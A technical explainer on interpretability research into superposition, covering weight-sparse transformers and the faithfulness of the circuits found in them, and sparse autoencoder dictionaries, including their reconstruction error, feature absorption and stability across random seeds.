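If superposition makes neurons hard to read, one remedy is to look for the hidden directions after training, as dictionaries do. Another is to train models in which superposition is difficult. *Softmax Linear Units*, a 2022 study led by Elhage, tried this with SoLU, the activation function that makes neurons compete:

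$$\mathrm{SoLU}(x) = x \odot \mathrm{softmax}(x)$$

The softmax gives each neuron in the layer a share of a fixed total, with most of it going to neurons with large inputs. If four neurons have inputs of 4, 0, 0 and 0, the first keeps 95% of its value. If the same-sized signal is spread evenly, with inputs of 2, 2, 2 and 2, each neuron keeps only 25% of its value, or 0.5. This penalises features spread over many neurons.

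People could interpret more of the neurons in models that used SoLU. But to preserve performance, these models rescale the layer's activations after applying SoLU, which can make small activations large enough for later layers to use. SoLU may therefore have made some features easier to see while hiding others in weak activity across many neurons. The number of interpretable neurons would rise in either case, so we can't tell from it whether SoLU reduced superposition or only made it harder to notice.

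### Transformers with few weights

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, restricted the connections between neurons. If a dense model is a noisy simulation of a larger sparse network, one can try to train a sparse network directly. The OpenAI team trained small GPT-2-style models on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. A neuron with so few connections can't easily share a concept with many others. The team also kept only a quarter of the activations.

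The team then wrote 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task they searched for the smallest part of the model that could still do it, replacing everything else with its average activation. At the same task performance, these circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those from a dense model with a similar loss on ordinary code.

The circuit for quotation marks has only 12 nodes and nine connections, and two of its nodes are MLP neurons:

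1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron is active on any opening quotation mark. A second neuron is positive on double marks and negative on single ones.
2. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the string.
3. The copied value raises the probability of the matching closing mark.

This is a complete account of what two MLP neurons do on one task. These neurons and the head's relevant channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. Some, but not all, of the circuit's nodes also have a single meaning on ordinary code.

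A second circuit determines whether the model closes one list bracket or two. It detects opening brackets and averages the result over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues realised that this average should fall as a list gets longer, so they predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists. The full model did fail on them, as did dense models of similar ability. This result is stronger evidence for their explanation than the size of the circuit, because the prediction concerns inputs that the team had not used to find it. But the circuit is harder to trace. Its six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and other components that the simplified description omits have 1,217 more.

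*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights instead of circuits. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be interpreted individually, far more than in dense models.

Weight-sparse models are easier to understand, but according to Gao and colleagues they need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of comparable ability. In a model of fixed total size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the model larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both, but the team had difficulty keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. In a separate post, *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao praised the method for reliably excluding interference between weights,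 but called the compute needed for training a "terrible cost".

The superposition hypothesis predicts this loss of capability, but the loss isn't a clean test of it, because zeroing 999 weights in 1,000 would probably harm a model even if all its neurons were monosemantic. Even with the constraint, concepts in the more complex tasks were still spread over several nodes that also had other functions. Gao and colleagues suggest that a small amount of superposition may be useful even in these models, or that the models need to be much wider.

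To learn about ordinary, dense models, the team also trained sparse models together with maps that translate a sparse model's activations into a dense model's. In a result they call preliminary, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change, which made the dense model much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark.

### Unfaithful circuits

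A small, readable circuit can be an inaccurate account of the model it came from. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, trained his own weight-sparse models on simple stories and repeated Gao and colleagues' main comparison on three language tasks. On two, sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model, as Gao and colleagues had found. On the third, choosing between a full stop and a question mark, only some of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller.

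Drori then gave the search an artificial task that the model doesn't normally do. The correct next word was "is" after a phrase about a man and "when" after one about a woman. The search still found a compact circuit, with about 30 nodes, that was right more than 95% of the time. The real version of the task, with "he" and "she", needed about ten nodes.

This is possible because the search can choose which parts to remove. A commenter on Drori's post explained that in a large network, one can find sets of components whose removal causes errors that cancel out. The remaining part then does the task, although the full model doesn't do it that way.

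Drori found direct signs of such changes. In one full model, an attention head attended to a person's name to predict the pronoun. In the circuit, the same head attended equally to every word and relied on values that were large only at names. Another node was active on male names in the full model but negative on female names in the circuit, so a description based on the circuit would misstate that node's role in the full model.

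The circuits could also fail on new inputs. In sentences like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", the model should continue with "him", to match the first name. Drori ran the search 100 times on sentences in which the two people had opposite genders, and 77 runs reached the required performance. On these sentences, a circuit can succeed by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. The two rules give different answers when both people have the same gender. The full model was right on 81% of such sentences, but many of the circuits were almost always wrong, so they evidently used the second rule.

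Drori's results apply less directly to the original study because he set removed activations to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their averages. He chose zero because it gave smaller circuits. He later thought that averages might have been more faithful, but the circuit for the pronoun task would then have had about 100 nodes. Gao and colleagues had themselves written that average ablation is an imperfect test and that full confidence would require some form of causal scrubbing. But their successful prediction about long lists suggests that at least the circuit behind it reflects part of the full model's computation.

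Drori criticises the search for circuits, not weight-sparse training. A search that rewards only small size and good performance can find circuits the model doesn't use, so the comparison of circuit sizes would have to be repeated with a search that rewards faithfulness. The commenter proposed removing random or deliberately unfavourable sets of components, so that a circuit can't depend on one convenient combination of errors.

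## Dictionary learning: what it recovers from MLP neurons

Weight-sparse training makes neurons readable only in models built for the purpose, and it takes a lot of compute. Dictionary learning works on a finished model without changing it, searching the model's activations for directions that superposition would otherwise hide. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) chose it after trying to train models with very few active neurons. That approach failed because the neurons were still polysemantic, even when only one was active at a time.

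Training can favour a polysemantic neuron even when there is no superposition. Suppose a text has four equally common contexts, each followed by its own token, and the model has one neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron is on in only one context, the model predicts that context's token with certainty and otherwise guesses among three, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or 0.82. If the neuron is on in two contexts, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is lower, at ln 2, or 0.69.

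### How a sparse autoencoder works

The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network with one hidden layer. Its hidden units are the latents, and there are normally more of them than there are numbers in the activation vector *x*:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\bigr), \qquad \hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

The encoder, on the left, subtracts a learned constant vector $b_{\text{dec}}$ and computes how active each latent is. The decoder multiplies each latent's activation $f_i$ by that latent's direction $d_i$ and adds up the results. Training adjusts all these weights to minimise

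$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, called the L1 penalty, increases with the latents' activations, so training keeps most latents at zero on any given token. Researchers choose the constant λ to set the balance between the two terms. They also fix the length of every direction at 1, since training could otherwise reduce the penalty by making the activations smaller and the directions longer. Penalising the number of active latents would be more natural, but a count changes in jumps, and gradient descent needs a quantity that changes smoothly.

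Sparsity makes the problem solvable, because 512 neuron activations can determine 4,096 unknown values only if nearly all of those values are zero. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) connects this to superposition, which benefits a model only if its features are sparse. A search for sparse combinations may therefore find the features if they exist.

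Solving the dictionary learning problem exactly would take too much computation. Bricken and colleagues also didn't want an algorithm so powerful that it might recover features the model itself can't read out. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has almost the same structure as an MLP layer, so its ability to recover features should be similar.

Here is an invented example with two neurons and four latents. The activation vector is *x* = (3.6, 2.8), and subtracting $b_{\text{dec}}$ = (1, 1) gives (2.6, 1.8). For simplicity, each latent's encoder weights equal its direction, and each encoder bias is −0.5.

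| Latent | Direction | Dot product with (2.6, 1.8) | Activation after bias and ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.6, 0.8) | 3 | 2.5 |
| 2 | (−0.6, −0.8) | −3 | 0 |
| 3 | (0.8, −0.6) | 1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | (−0.8, 0.6) | −1 | 0 |

The decoder returns (1, 1) + 2.5 × (0.6, 0.8) + 0.5 × (0.8, −0.6), or (2.9, 2.7). The squared error is 0.7² + 0.1² = 0.5. With λ = 1 the penalty is 3, so the loss is 3.5.

### Gated and TopK dictionaries

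With encoder biases of zero, the two active latents in the example would have activations of 3 and 1, and the reconstruction would be perfect. The loss would nevertheless rise to 4, because the penalty would be 4. If the right activation of a latent is *a* and the active directions are at right angles, training minimises

$$(a - f)^2 + \lambda f, \qquad \text{which gives } f = a - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}$$

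Every active latent comes out too low by λ/2, and latents that should be weaker than that disappear. This fault is called shrinkage.

Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, traced it to the encoder's two jobs, which are to decide whether a latent is active and to estimate how strongly. Their gated SAE separates these jobs:

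$$f = \mathbf{1}\bigl[\pi(x) > 0\bigr] \odot \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(W_{\text{mag}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{mag}}\bigr)$$

The first factor is a gate, equal to 1 when the latent's gate score π is positive and 0 otherwise. The L1 penalty applies only to the positive gate scores, so the second factor could return 3 and 1 in the example. Training can't adjust a gate directly, because small changes to its score usually don't change its output. Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore added a second reconstruction error, calculated from the gate scores. Because the two parts of the encoder share most of their weights, the gated SAE is equivalent to one with a JumpReLU activation function, which leaves a number unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold and otherwise sets it to zero.

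The tests of gated SAEs covered the MLP neurons of a one-layer model, and the MLP outputs, attention outputs and residual streams of two larger models. Gated SAEs removed the shrinkage and typically needed half as many active latents as standard SAEs for a similar reconstruction. Raters who didn't know which kind of SAE a latent came from found latents from both kinds about equally interpretable. The gated latents scored 0.13 points higher on a scale from 0 to 2, with an uncertainty interval whose lower end was zero.

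Gao and colleagues dropped the penalty altogether. Their TopK encoder keeps the *k* largest values and sets the rest to zero:

$$f = \mathrm{TopK}\bigl(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}})\bigr)$$

TopK reconstructs the example exactly with *k* = 2, but with *k* = 1 it keeps only the first latent and the squared error is 1. Researchers using TopK also don't have to search by trial and error for a λ that gives the sparsity they want. At equal sparsity, TopK reconstructed activations better than the original design and about as well as the gated one. A drawback is that it uses the same number of latents for every token, whether the token is a comma or the end of a long argument.

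Many latents also die during training, meaning they stop responding to any input. Without countermeasures, Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% of latents die. They reduced this to 7% in their largest dictionary by starting the encoder as a transposed copy of the decoder and adding a loss that trains dead latents to model the remaining error. Bricken and colleagues had instead periodically reset dead latents to point towards activations the SAE was reconstructing badly.

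### The test on 512 neurons

Bricken and colleagues studied a transformer with a residual stream of width 128, one attention layer, and one MLP layer of 512 neurons. They called it "the simplest language model we profoundly don't understand". They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion vectors of neuron activations, recorded after the activation function. Most of their analysis concerns a dictionary with 4,096 latents, eight per neuron. They excluded its 168 dead latents and another 292 that were hardly ever active.

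Adam Jermyn, a co-author of the paper, rated 412 samples of activations from 162 latents and neurons without knowing which were which. The samples ranged from weak to strong activations. He scored them out of 14, based on his confidence in an interpretation, how specific it was, and whether it fitted both the active tokens and the effects on the output. The median was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, where 0 means that he couldn't form a hypothesis. Weak activations fitted the interpretations less well than strong ones. The ratings depend on the judgement of one person who had a stake in the result.

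Anthropic's language model Claude wrote descriptions of latents and neurons, then used them to predict activations on new text. Its predictions were much better for latents. It also used the descriptions to pick out the tokens that a latent or neuron makes more likely, and was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, where guessing would give 50%.

As a control, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries of each of the model's weight matrices, which destroys whatever the model had learned, and trained a dictionary on the shuffled model's activations. Its latents had a higher median score for predicted activations than those from the real model. Many of them responded to a single token, which is easy to describe. But Jermyn rated these latents lower, and Claude's predictions of their effects on the output were no better than chance. A latent with a clear label may therefore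 reflect a pattern in the text rather than something the model has learned.

Replacing the neurons' activations with the reconstruction from 4,096 latents avoided 79% of the increase in loss caused by setting the MLP activations to zero. The largest dictionary avoided 94.5%. Bricken and colleagues consider these percentages overestimates, because in informal experiments a transformer trained from scratch with a small MLP scored about as high. A stricter test would replace the real activations with ones predicted from the written descriptions. They estimated that running it on a single text of 4,096 tokens with 100,000 latents would have cost $12,500 to $25,000 at 2023 prices.

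The latents were also fairly reproducible. In a second transformer that differed only in its random starting point, the activations of a typical latent's best match had a correlation of 0.72 with the original's, compared with 0.46 for neurons. In a comment published with the paper, Neel Nanda reported replicating the main results on another one-layer model. Only 4% of his latents corresponded closely to a single neuron, and 92% were spread over many.

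### A latent for Arabic script

Bricken and colleagues traced several latents from the input text to the model's predictions. They deliberately chose easy cases, such as writing systems and DNA sequences, where a program can check a latent's label from the characters.

One latent responds to Arabic script, which makes up only 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active, and 98% of those on which its activation is above 5. Among tokens that barely activate it, 25% are in Arabic script. The latent also misses some Arabic text, such as some instances of the prefix "al-", where another latent for Arabic is active instead.

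Nobody would have found this latent by examining neurons one at a time. Its direction has weights of at least 0.1 in magnitude on 27 neurons. The neuron with the most similar activity responds to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic is a tiny part. The team found only one Arabic example in total when it checked the top 20 passages for each of the 512 neurons.

To work out the latent's effect on the output, they multiplied its direction by the MLP's output weights and then by the unembedding matrix. Most tokens scored near zero, but a separate group scored clearly higher. These were Arabic characters and the fragments the tokenizer builds them from.

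Setting the latent to zero made the model worse at predicting Arabic tokens. After a prompt that counted from 1 to 10, fixing the latent at its highest observed value changed the continuation to match the latent's label. These interventions are good evidence that the model uses the direction, because the dictionary's training involved only the activations and never the model's output.

The second transformer also has an Arabic latent, and its activations correlate at 0.91 with those of the Arabic latent in the first. Their effects on the logits correlate at only 0.23. Both latents raise the logits of Arabic tokens, but their small effects on all the other tokens are mostly unrelated, and Bricken and colleagues suspect that these small effects are interference.

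### Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4

Repeating the experiment on a large model takes a lot of compute. Bricken and colleagues calculated that for an MLP layer with 10,000 neurons, a dictionary 100 times as wide would need about 20 billion parameters. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) therefore applied the method to the residual stream of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model. The stream has fewer dimensions than an MLP layer has neurons. They also suspected that models often compute one feature across several MLP layers, in which case its parts are combined only in the stream.

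*Scaling Monosemanticity* trained dictionaries with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on residual stream activations from the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet. Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance. In the largest dictionary, 65% of the latents were dead, leaving about 12 million live ones.

Many latents were far more abstract than the one for Arabic script. One responds to a misspelt variable name in Python, C or Scheme, but not to the same misspelling in an English sentence. It also responds to division by zero and invalid arguments. When Templeton and colleagues raised it to three times its maximum, the model produced an error message for correct code. When they set it to a large negative value, the model gave the output that buggy code would have produced without the bug.

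Another latent activates on the names of functions that add numbers, even those that do so by calling another function. Increasing its activation made the model give 3 as the output of a function that multiplies 1 by 2.

Most of these latents didn't closely match any single neuron in an earlier layer. In a random sample, 82% had no correlation above 0.3 with any such neuron. Automated descriptions worked better for randomly chosen latents than for randomly chosen neurons.

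But the dictionaries were far from complete. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, yet the largest dictionary had latents for only about 60% of them. Whether a concept had its own latent depended mostly on how often it occurred in the text. Templeton and colleagues estimated that capturing a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would require a dictionary with around a billion live latents. They thought that finding all the features in every layer with their methods would take much more compute than training the model did.

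Gao and colleagues used 40 billion tokens to train a dictionary with 16 million latents on GPT-4's residual stream, five sixths of the way through the model. Within the GPT-4 family, they found that larger models needed more latents to reach the same reconstruction error, so a dictionary of fixed size reconstructs activations less accurately as models grow.

We learn little about any particular MLP layer from either project, because the residual stream adds up the outputs of all the layers before it. A direction that represents coding errors could come from one MLP layer, from ten, or partly from attention heads. Steering shows that later layers respond to the direction, but not which weights produced it.

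### Open dictionaries for every layer

Few researchers outside the large companies can afford to train dictionaries at this scale, so open collections are important. For the first Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind (2024) trained more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million latents in total. They cover the output of every layer and sublayer of the Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Some are trained on MLP outputs, so unlike the dictionaries for Claude and GPT-4, they isolate what a single MLP layer adds to the residual stream.

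Its successor, *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), extends this to all layers and sublayers of five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The SAEs use JumpReLU. Google's download page for part of the collection, *gemma scope 2 4b it*, lists SAEs at three sites in every layer, for both the pretrained models and the versions trained to follow instructions. The collection also includes transcoders, covered in a later section, which predict an MLP layer's output from its input.

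*Gemma-4-E2B SAE Atlas*, a collection uploaded by an individual user, offers SAEs for every layer of one small model in the newer Gemma 4 family, but only on the residual stream. The layer 8 SAE explains 97% of the variance, but such a high score can mean little when the SAE is far from sparse, and this one uses an average of 1,151 active latents to rebuild a vector of 1,536 numbers.

Bricken and colleagues trained their dictionary on the activations of MLP neurons. A dictionary trained on the MLP layer's output is different, because the output weights have already combined those activations, usually into far fewer dimensions. Such a dictionary can describe the layer's output without showing which neurons contributed to it.

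### From directions to weights

Dictionaries on MLP neurons are the most favourable case for learning about the weights. Let *r* be the residual stream that enters the layer, so that the neurons' activations are $\sigma(W_{\text{in}}\,r)$. Replacing these activations with the reconstruction gives

$$\mathrm{MLP}(r) \approx W_{\text{out}}\, b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i\; W_{\text{out}}\, d_i$$

Each latent therefore writes a fixed vector, $W_{\text{out}}\,d_i$, to the residual stream. In a one-layer model, the unembedding matrix converts this vector almost directly into token scores. Bricken and colleagues traced the Arabic latent to its output this way, so this half of the account does use the model's weights.

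The other half doesn't. If $e_i$ is the latent's row of encoder weights and $c_i$ its bias, its activation is

$$f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(e_i \cdot (\sigma(W_{\text{in}}\,r) - b_{\text{dec}}) + c_i\bigr)$$

This formula still contains the original layer, with all its input weights and its nonlinearity. Examples show that the latent is active on Arabic text, but not how the 512 neurons combine their inputs from the residual stream to activate it. The reconstruction recovered 79% of the loss, but the SAE only re-encoded the result of the computation that needs explaining, which the model's own neurons had already done.

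The SAE also adds weights that are not part of the model. The MLP layer in the one-layer model has 2 × 128 × 512 weights, or 131,072, while the dictionary with 4,096 latents has about 4.2 million, 32 times as many. The Arabic latent has not yet increased the share of the model's parameters that are explained, because each neuron it draws on also contributes to other latents, and nobody has accounted for all of that neuron's weights. Researchers have, however, gained a large set of directions, many of which they can label, detect in new text and use to change the model's behaviour.

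## What dictionaries leave unexplained

A dictionary never reconstructs an activation exactly. The missing part could contain whatever a researcher is looking for, and a larger dictionary may not recover it. The part it does reconstruct is also in doubt, because latents can have clear labels without being the units the model uses to compute.

### A floor under the reconstruction error

Gao and colleagues, who trained the dictionaries for GPT-4, measured how the error falls as dictionaries grow. If *C* is the compute spent on a dictionary, as a fraction of GPT-4's pretraining compute, their fitted curve for the share of variance left unexplained is

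$$L(C) = 0.09 + 0.056\,C^{-0.084}$$

The first term is constant, and halving the second takes about 3,800 times as much compute. If the curve held that far, a dictionary trained with as much compute as GPT-4's pretraining would still leave 14.6% of the variance unexplained.

A second fit covers dictionaries trained until they stop improving, with *n* latents of which *k* are active on each token:

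$$L(n,k) = 0.61\,k^{0.26}\,n^{-(0.017 + 0.042 \ln k)} + 0.27\,k^{-0.085}$$

Again the last term doesn't depend on the size of the dictionary. The formula (not measurement) gives these shares of unexplained variance:

| Active latents | 32,768 latents | 1 million | 16 million | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 47% | 36% | 30% | 20% |
| 128 | 39% | 28% | 23% | 18% |
| 512 | 33% | 22% | 19% | 16% |

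More active latents lower the floor, but people then have more latents to read on every token. The floor is 9% in one fit and 16 to 20% in the other, so its exact value is uncertain. Gao and colleagues were initially unsure that there should be a floor, but both curves fitted much better with one. They suggest that activations may contain structure other than sparse features or, in the extreme case, plain noise.

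The remainder is more than noise that the model ignores, because removing it hurts performance. When Gao and colleagues replaced the activations at one layer of GPT-4 with the reconstruction from 16 million latents, the model performed like one trained with about 10% of the compute, far below Greenblatt's target of 90%.

### When one direction dominates the score

The share of variance explained can also hide a large error. In the middle layers of many models, a few activation values are enormous. Early MLP layers write these massive activations, which draw the attention of later heads to particular tokens. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that 70 to 99.9% of the variance in ten models lay along a single direction, the first principal component. If *w* is this direction's share of the variance, the total unexplained share *U* splits into

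$$U_{\text{total}} = w\,U_{\text{first}} + (1 - w)\,U_{\text{rest}}$$

Dictionaries reconstruct the dominant direction almost perfectly. Because that direction holds nearly all the variance, a dictionary can explain almost all of the total while missing much of the variance in other directions. In Qwen2.5-7B, Delisle and Tan's dictionaries explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained.

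Many published dictionaries don't have this problem. For the first Gemma Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries, the total error and the error outside the dominant direction typically differ by 5% or less. For Gemma Scope 2, the error outside the dominant direction is about twice the total. OpenAI's dictionaries avoid the problem because the team first rescaled every activation to the same length. It did the same for GPT-4, so massive activations probably don't distort the scaling curves much.

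### The predictable part of the error

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied the error vector $e = x - \hat{x}$, the part of an activation $x$ that a dictionary misses. They fitted a linear map *B* to predict *e* from *x*, using 150,000 activations from Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models, and tested it on 97,000 others. They report that about half of the error vector was predictable, though the figure ranged from 15 to 72% between dictionaries. A linear function of the activation also predicted the error's squared length, explaining 70 to 95% of the variance.

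Features without a latent would produce this kind of error. Suppose a dictionary has no latent for a feature with direction *u*, at right angles to all the others. The error on each token then contains (*u* · *x*)*u*, which is a linear function of *x*. If several such features are missing, each with a value $x_i$ of 0 or 1, the squared length of the error is

$$\lVert e \rVert^2 = \sum_i x_i^2 = \sum_i x_i$$

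which is linear too. A linear map can't fully predict errors that arise because the encoder switches latents on at the wrong moment, or because a feature isn't a single direction.

The map does more than correct reconstructions that are too short. They are about 10% too short, but if the map corrected only that, the predicted error would point in the same direction as the activation, with a cosine near 1. The actual cosine was around 0.5.

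In the middle layers that Engels and colleagues studied most closely, the linear part of the error shrank as dictionaries grew. The part that the linear map misses, which they call nonlinear error, stayed roughly constant at a given sparsity, though it fell slightly in some other layers. If the middle-layer pattern continues, no dictionary of this kind, however large, will remove the nonlinear error there. Large dictionaries also made their biggest errors on much the same tokens as small ones.

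Engels and colleagues then trained a new dictionary on each part of one dictionary's error. The dictionary for the linear part left 54% of the variance unexplained, and the one for the nonlinear part left 59%. The nonlinear dictionary's latents were also about five percentage points less interpretable. Engels and colleagues infer that the nonlinear part contains fewer features that the original dictionary hasn't learned. But these gaps are small, and the two parts may differ only in degree. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) applies the same error test to dictionaries for a single domain, on the hypothesis that much of their error comes from linear features they haven't learned.

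The nonlinear part of the error affects the model's performance. When Engels and colleagues added either part of the error back to the reconstruction, the loss improved roughly in proportion to the size of that part. Some researchers had also worried that reconstruction errors harm a model more than random changes of the same size. Engels and colleagues cite later work, some of it by Heimersheim, that found no extra harm when the random changes pointed from one real activation towards another.

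### Making the error smaller

Since an encoder computes all its latents in one step, it may produce a poor combination even when the dictionary allows a better one. Engels and colleagues tested this by keeping a dictionary's directions and replacing its encoder with a search for a better combination on each token. The unexplained variance fell by only 3 to 5%, and the nonlinear error hardly changed, so a weak encoder is not the main cause of the error. Dictionaries for the preceding layer and its components predicted 6 to 10% of the total error. This could help someone trace a computation through several layers, but most of the error would remain.

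Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training their dictionaries and added it back to the reconstruction. The error in the remaining directions fell by 34% in Qwen2.5-7B but by less than 5% in the other models. On tokens with massive activations, the dictionaries had been using nearly all of their 64 active latents to rebuild one direction.

A larger improvement came from changing the model instead of the dictionary. Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025), in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, inserted finished dictionaries into Gemma 2 models and trained small corrections to the weights of the later layers. They replaced each weight matrix *W* with

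$$W' = W + AB$$

where *A* and *B* are thin matrices with few parameters. Training pushed the predictions of the model with the dictionary towards those of the original model without it. After 15 million tokens, this had removed 30 to 55% of the extra loss that the dictionaries caused.

The effect was larger with several dictionaries in the model at once. In Llama-3.1-8B, seven dictionaries raised the loss to 7.83, meaning the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 1 in 2,500. Fine-tuning lowered the loss to 2.78, or about 1 in 16. Without fine-tuning, errors from different layers accumulate so quickly that researchers usually add back what the dictionaries missed when they trace circuits.

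But fine-tuning also changes what the dictionary explains. In the Gemma experiments, fine-tuning changed only the layers after the dictionary, so the same activation still produced the same latents and the same error. The later layers had learned to work with what the dictionary preserved. If the original model answers a question using information that the dictionary drops, the adapted model may reach the same answer from other information. A researcher who traces the adapted model will then describe a computation that the original doesn't perform.

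Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a changed model may be unacceptable for some purposes. They point out that inserting a dictionary already alters the model, and that fine-tuning brings its predictions and later activations closer to the original's. This is a good reason to prefer the adapted model for work that needs a dictionary in place. But fine-tuning doesn't explain 30 to 55% of what was missing, because it adds no latents to the dictionary. The loss also got worse on 37% of tokens.

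### Splitting and absorption

Even a perfect reconstruction wouldn't show that the latents are the model's own units. One reason is feature splitting, in which one latent in a small dictionary becomes several narrower latents in a larger one. For example, a small dictionary might have one latent for punctuation, while a larger one has separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks. The model is the same in both cases, so researchers can't tell how many features it has by counting latents.

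Larger dictionaries also find features that smaller ones miss entirely. The difficulty is to know when to stop. Leask and others argued in 2025 that no dictionary size gives the correct set of units, and a second dictionary trained on the first one's latents could break them into still more specific parts.

Another problem is feature absorption, in which a specific latent stops a more general one from activating when both should be active. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) gives the example of a dictionary with one latent for words that start with L and another for the token "lion". The "lion" latent can stop the more general one from activating on "lion".

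Training for sparsity rewards absorption. Suppose "starts with L" and "lion" have perpendicular directions *u* and *v* of length 1, and both features have the value 1, so the activation is *u* + *v*. Separate latents for the two features rebuild it with activations of 1 each, for an L1 penalty of 2. A "lion" latent with the direction (*u* + *v*)/√2 can rebuild it alone with an activation of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41. In a TopK dictionary, absorption frees one of the *k* places for another latent.

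The general latent then has exceptions that its label doesn't mention. Someone who checks it on "lamp", "letter" and "ladder" will think the label is right, but the latent will miss "lion". If the feature were "this request is dangerous", an inactive latent would be poor evidence that a request is safe. Paulo and Belrose found no absorption in their own dictionaries for MLP layers, but they warn that the usual test was developed mostly on the residual stream and might not detect absorption in MLP layers.

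### Different random seeds

If dictionaries find units that belong to the model, two dictionaries trained on the same activations should find the same units. Paulo and Belrose trained two dictionaries of 32,768 latents on the sixth MLP layer of Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order but different random starting weights. They paired latents across the two dictionaries to maximize the pairs' overall similarity, and counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder weights each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its partner's.

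By this test, the two dictionaries shared 42% of their latents. Dictionaries with 131,000 latents for an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Even with nine dictionaries for the Pythia layer, about 35% of a typical dictionary's latents appeared in none of the others. Larger dictionaries shared fewer latents, and longer training increased the overlap.

Some latents without a partner were still interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its automatic description scored 0.865 out of 1. The closest available partner in the other dictionary responded to fragments inside longer, often non-English words, so that dictionary had no separate latent for a pattern people could easily recognise. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations rather than a complete list of the model's features.

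In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK dictionaries on the residual stream of GPT-2 and counted how often each latent's direction reappeared in the other runs. About half of the latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. The unstable latents were active less often and mostly responded to surface patterns such as parts of words. Setting them to zero did much less damage than setting stable latents to zero, even when the researchers zeroed four times as many unstable latents.

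The unstable latents' directions also came from a similar region of the activation space in each run. In the earlier days-of-the-week example, seven latents could represent the circle's plane, but so could seven others rotated by a few degrees, so different runs might produce different sets. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data. They placed 20 of 100 known features in a single plane. Those 20 rarely matched individual latents, while the other 80 reappeared in nearly every run.

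This explains some of the disagreement between seeds without treating unstable latents as noise. But the region that the real unstable latents occupy is large, with an effective dimension of about 60% of the residual stream's width, so knowing that the region recurs still leaves much unexplained. Gerasimov and colleagues also don't claim that every unstable latent arises this way.

Delisle and Tan reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They ranked latents by how much the loss rose when they set each one to zero. In five of their ten models, between 43 and 48 of the 50 most important latents had no counterpart in another run on average, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 random latents. They traced this to the dominant direction. Suppose that direction is (1, 0) and the dictionary has to rebuild the vector (6, 0). It can do so in two ways:

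- One latent with direction (1, 0) and an activation of 6.
- Two latents with directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), each with an activation of 5, whose second coordinates cancel.

A dictionary can reconstruct the vector (6, 0) exactly with one latent that points along it, or with two latents that contribute (3, 4) and (3, −4). TopK training favours neither solution as long as the dictionary can spare an extra active latent, so each seed finds its own combination of partly aligned latents. Removing one of the two latents can leave (3, 4), which has a large unwanted component, so each latent seems very important to the model. An L1 penalty would favour the single latent, because its total activation is 6 instead of 10. When Delisle and Tan added a small L1 penalty to their GPT-2 dictionaries, the share of the top 50 latents with a counterpart in another seed's dictionary rose from 6% to 95%,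 and the reconstruction error hardly changed.

Latents partly aligned with the dominant direction make up only about 1% of a dictionary, so stable latents can carry most of the signal overall even though unstable ones fill the top of an importance ranking. A researcher who picks latents by importance should exclude the partly aligned ones. When Delisle and Tan did so, which required no retraining, 77.5 to 96% of the top 50 had counterparts. Reproducible latents still aren't necessarily the units the model uses, because a training method with a consistent bias can produce the same wrong decomposition every time.

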